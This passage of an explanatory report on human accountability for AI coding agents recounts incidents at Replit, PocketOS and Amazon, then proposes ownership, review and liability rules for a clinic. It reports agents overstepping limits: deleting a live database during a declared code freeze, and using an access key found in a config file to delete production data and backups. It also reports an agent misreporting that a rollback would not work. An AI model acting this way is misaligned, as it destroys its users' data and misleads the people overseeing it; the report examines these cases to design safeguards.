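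It also fails the tracing condition. The engineer accepted responsibility without understanding edits 8 and 33, while the manager understood the appointments but not what the agent might do to the code. The condition requires both in one person, so the clinic can't meet it by combining two people's partial knowledge. An engineer who had read all three edits and asked the manager about the plan would come much closer to meeting it.

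### What happened at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database and then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data himself and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options, Fortune (2025) reported.

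Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and promised to investigate, according to NDTV. The company did not blame its customer. Masad also pointed out that the product had backups that could be restored with one click, which contradicts what the agent had told Lemkin. Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes adds an approver. Separating the databases replaces an instruction that the agent could ignore with a barrier. This was the right response, because no reviewer could have stopped a command that had already run.

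A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a login problem. According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, the agent found an access key in a configuration file and used it to delete the live database and all the backups in nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, the founder, blamed both the agent and the design of Railway, his hosting provider. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that he and Railway later confirmed the data had been restored. PocketOS could not have claimed compensation under the new EU directive, which covers only individuals and excludes data used for business.

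### The disputed outages at Amazon

Amazon is a harder case because it disputes much of what the *Financial Times* has reported, and because it both makes coding agents and employs engineers who use them.

In December 2025, an outage hit a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, after engineers let AWS's own agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers using it, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. AWS told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It said the outage was extremely limited and affected only a tool that shows customers their costs.

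The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. An agent can take a bad action because somebody gave it too much access, and a second approver might have caught the mistake under either account. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, although The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

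In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that the company attributed the checkout outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a trend of incidents involving "Gen-AI assisted changes". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the newspaper's report that senior engineers would have to approve such changes.

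Amazon denies introducing any such rule. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also accepted that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

The internal documents make it hard to believe that AI was irrelevant. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. She adds that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, had written of introducing "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The phrase could mean senior approval or something milder, so it doesn't prove that the reported rule exists. We also don't know whether Amazon removed the reference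 because it was wrong or embarrassing.

A rule like the one reported could also create crumple zones. If one senior engineer approves the work of eight colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, the 40 approvals would fill an eight-hour day at 12 minutes each. The company would have a senior engineer's name on every change but no reason to think anyone had examined it properly.

### What to agree before the next chain

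A team can settle most of these questions on one page before an agent starts work. An owner here means the person who answers questions about a class of change and gets it repaired, whoever or whatever wrote it. The clinic's page might begin with this table:

| Class of change | Owner | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may book, move or cancel | Manager | The manager confirms the rule, and the engineer reads every line |
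| Stored appointments and patient records | Engineer | The engineer reads every line and restores a backup as a trial |
| Pages that patients use | Manager | Someone completes each changed task, including by keyboard |
| Outside libraries and services | Engineer | The engineer checks who maintains each new one and what it can access |
| Log messages and internal tidying | Engineer | An agent reviews the code, and the engineer reads a sample |

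Each class has one owner, because two people could each assume the other is checking. An edit that belongs to several classes must meet the requirements of all of them. For example, the engineer has to read Edit 22 because it changes how the booking rule finds free slots, even though it looks like internal tidying. The owner must be a person whose login no agent can use, or the records may end up like those at Bashi AI.

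**Approvers need the right to refuse a change without proving a fault.** Good reasons to refuse include a missing plan, an unexplained change to a test, and code that the approver can't explain after reading it. A refusal should leave the old version running and shouldn't count against the approver. If a director overrules the approver, the director should record the decision and approve the change personally, so that the approver's name isn't on somebody else's decision.

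**The time available for review should limit how much code the agents produce.** At 400 lines an hour, an engineer with two hours a day for careful reading can cover about 800 lines. The clinic's overnight chain had 700 lines that needed such reading, so one engineer could review them in a day. A second chain of the same size would have to wait until the next day. If the review isn't finished by noon, the release waits. The clinic should also name someone who may approve an urgent repair without the full review, and set a date for completing that review afterwards.

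**The agreement should also settle who pays.** The clinic should promise to pay for repairs and compensation, and not to punish or sue an approver who followed the procedure and honestly recorded what they had read. California already requires employers to cover the losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. The promise shouldn't protect someone who claims to have read code they never opened, or who lets an agent approve changes under their name.

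The clinic should write the vendor's current liability cap on the same page and ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers faults in code that an AI agent wrote. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI-related losses. If the clinic's insurer excludes them and the vendor's cap is $2,400, the clinic will pay almost the whole cost of a serious fault. Its director should know that before deciding how much code may be released unread.
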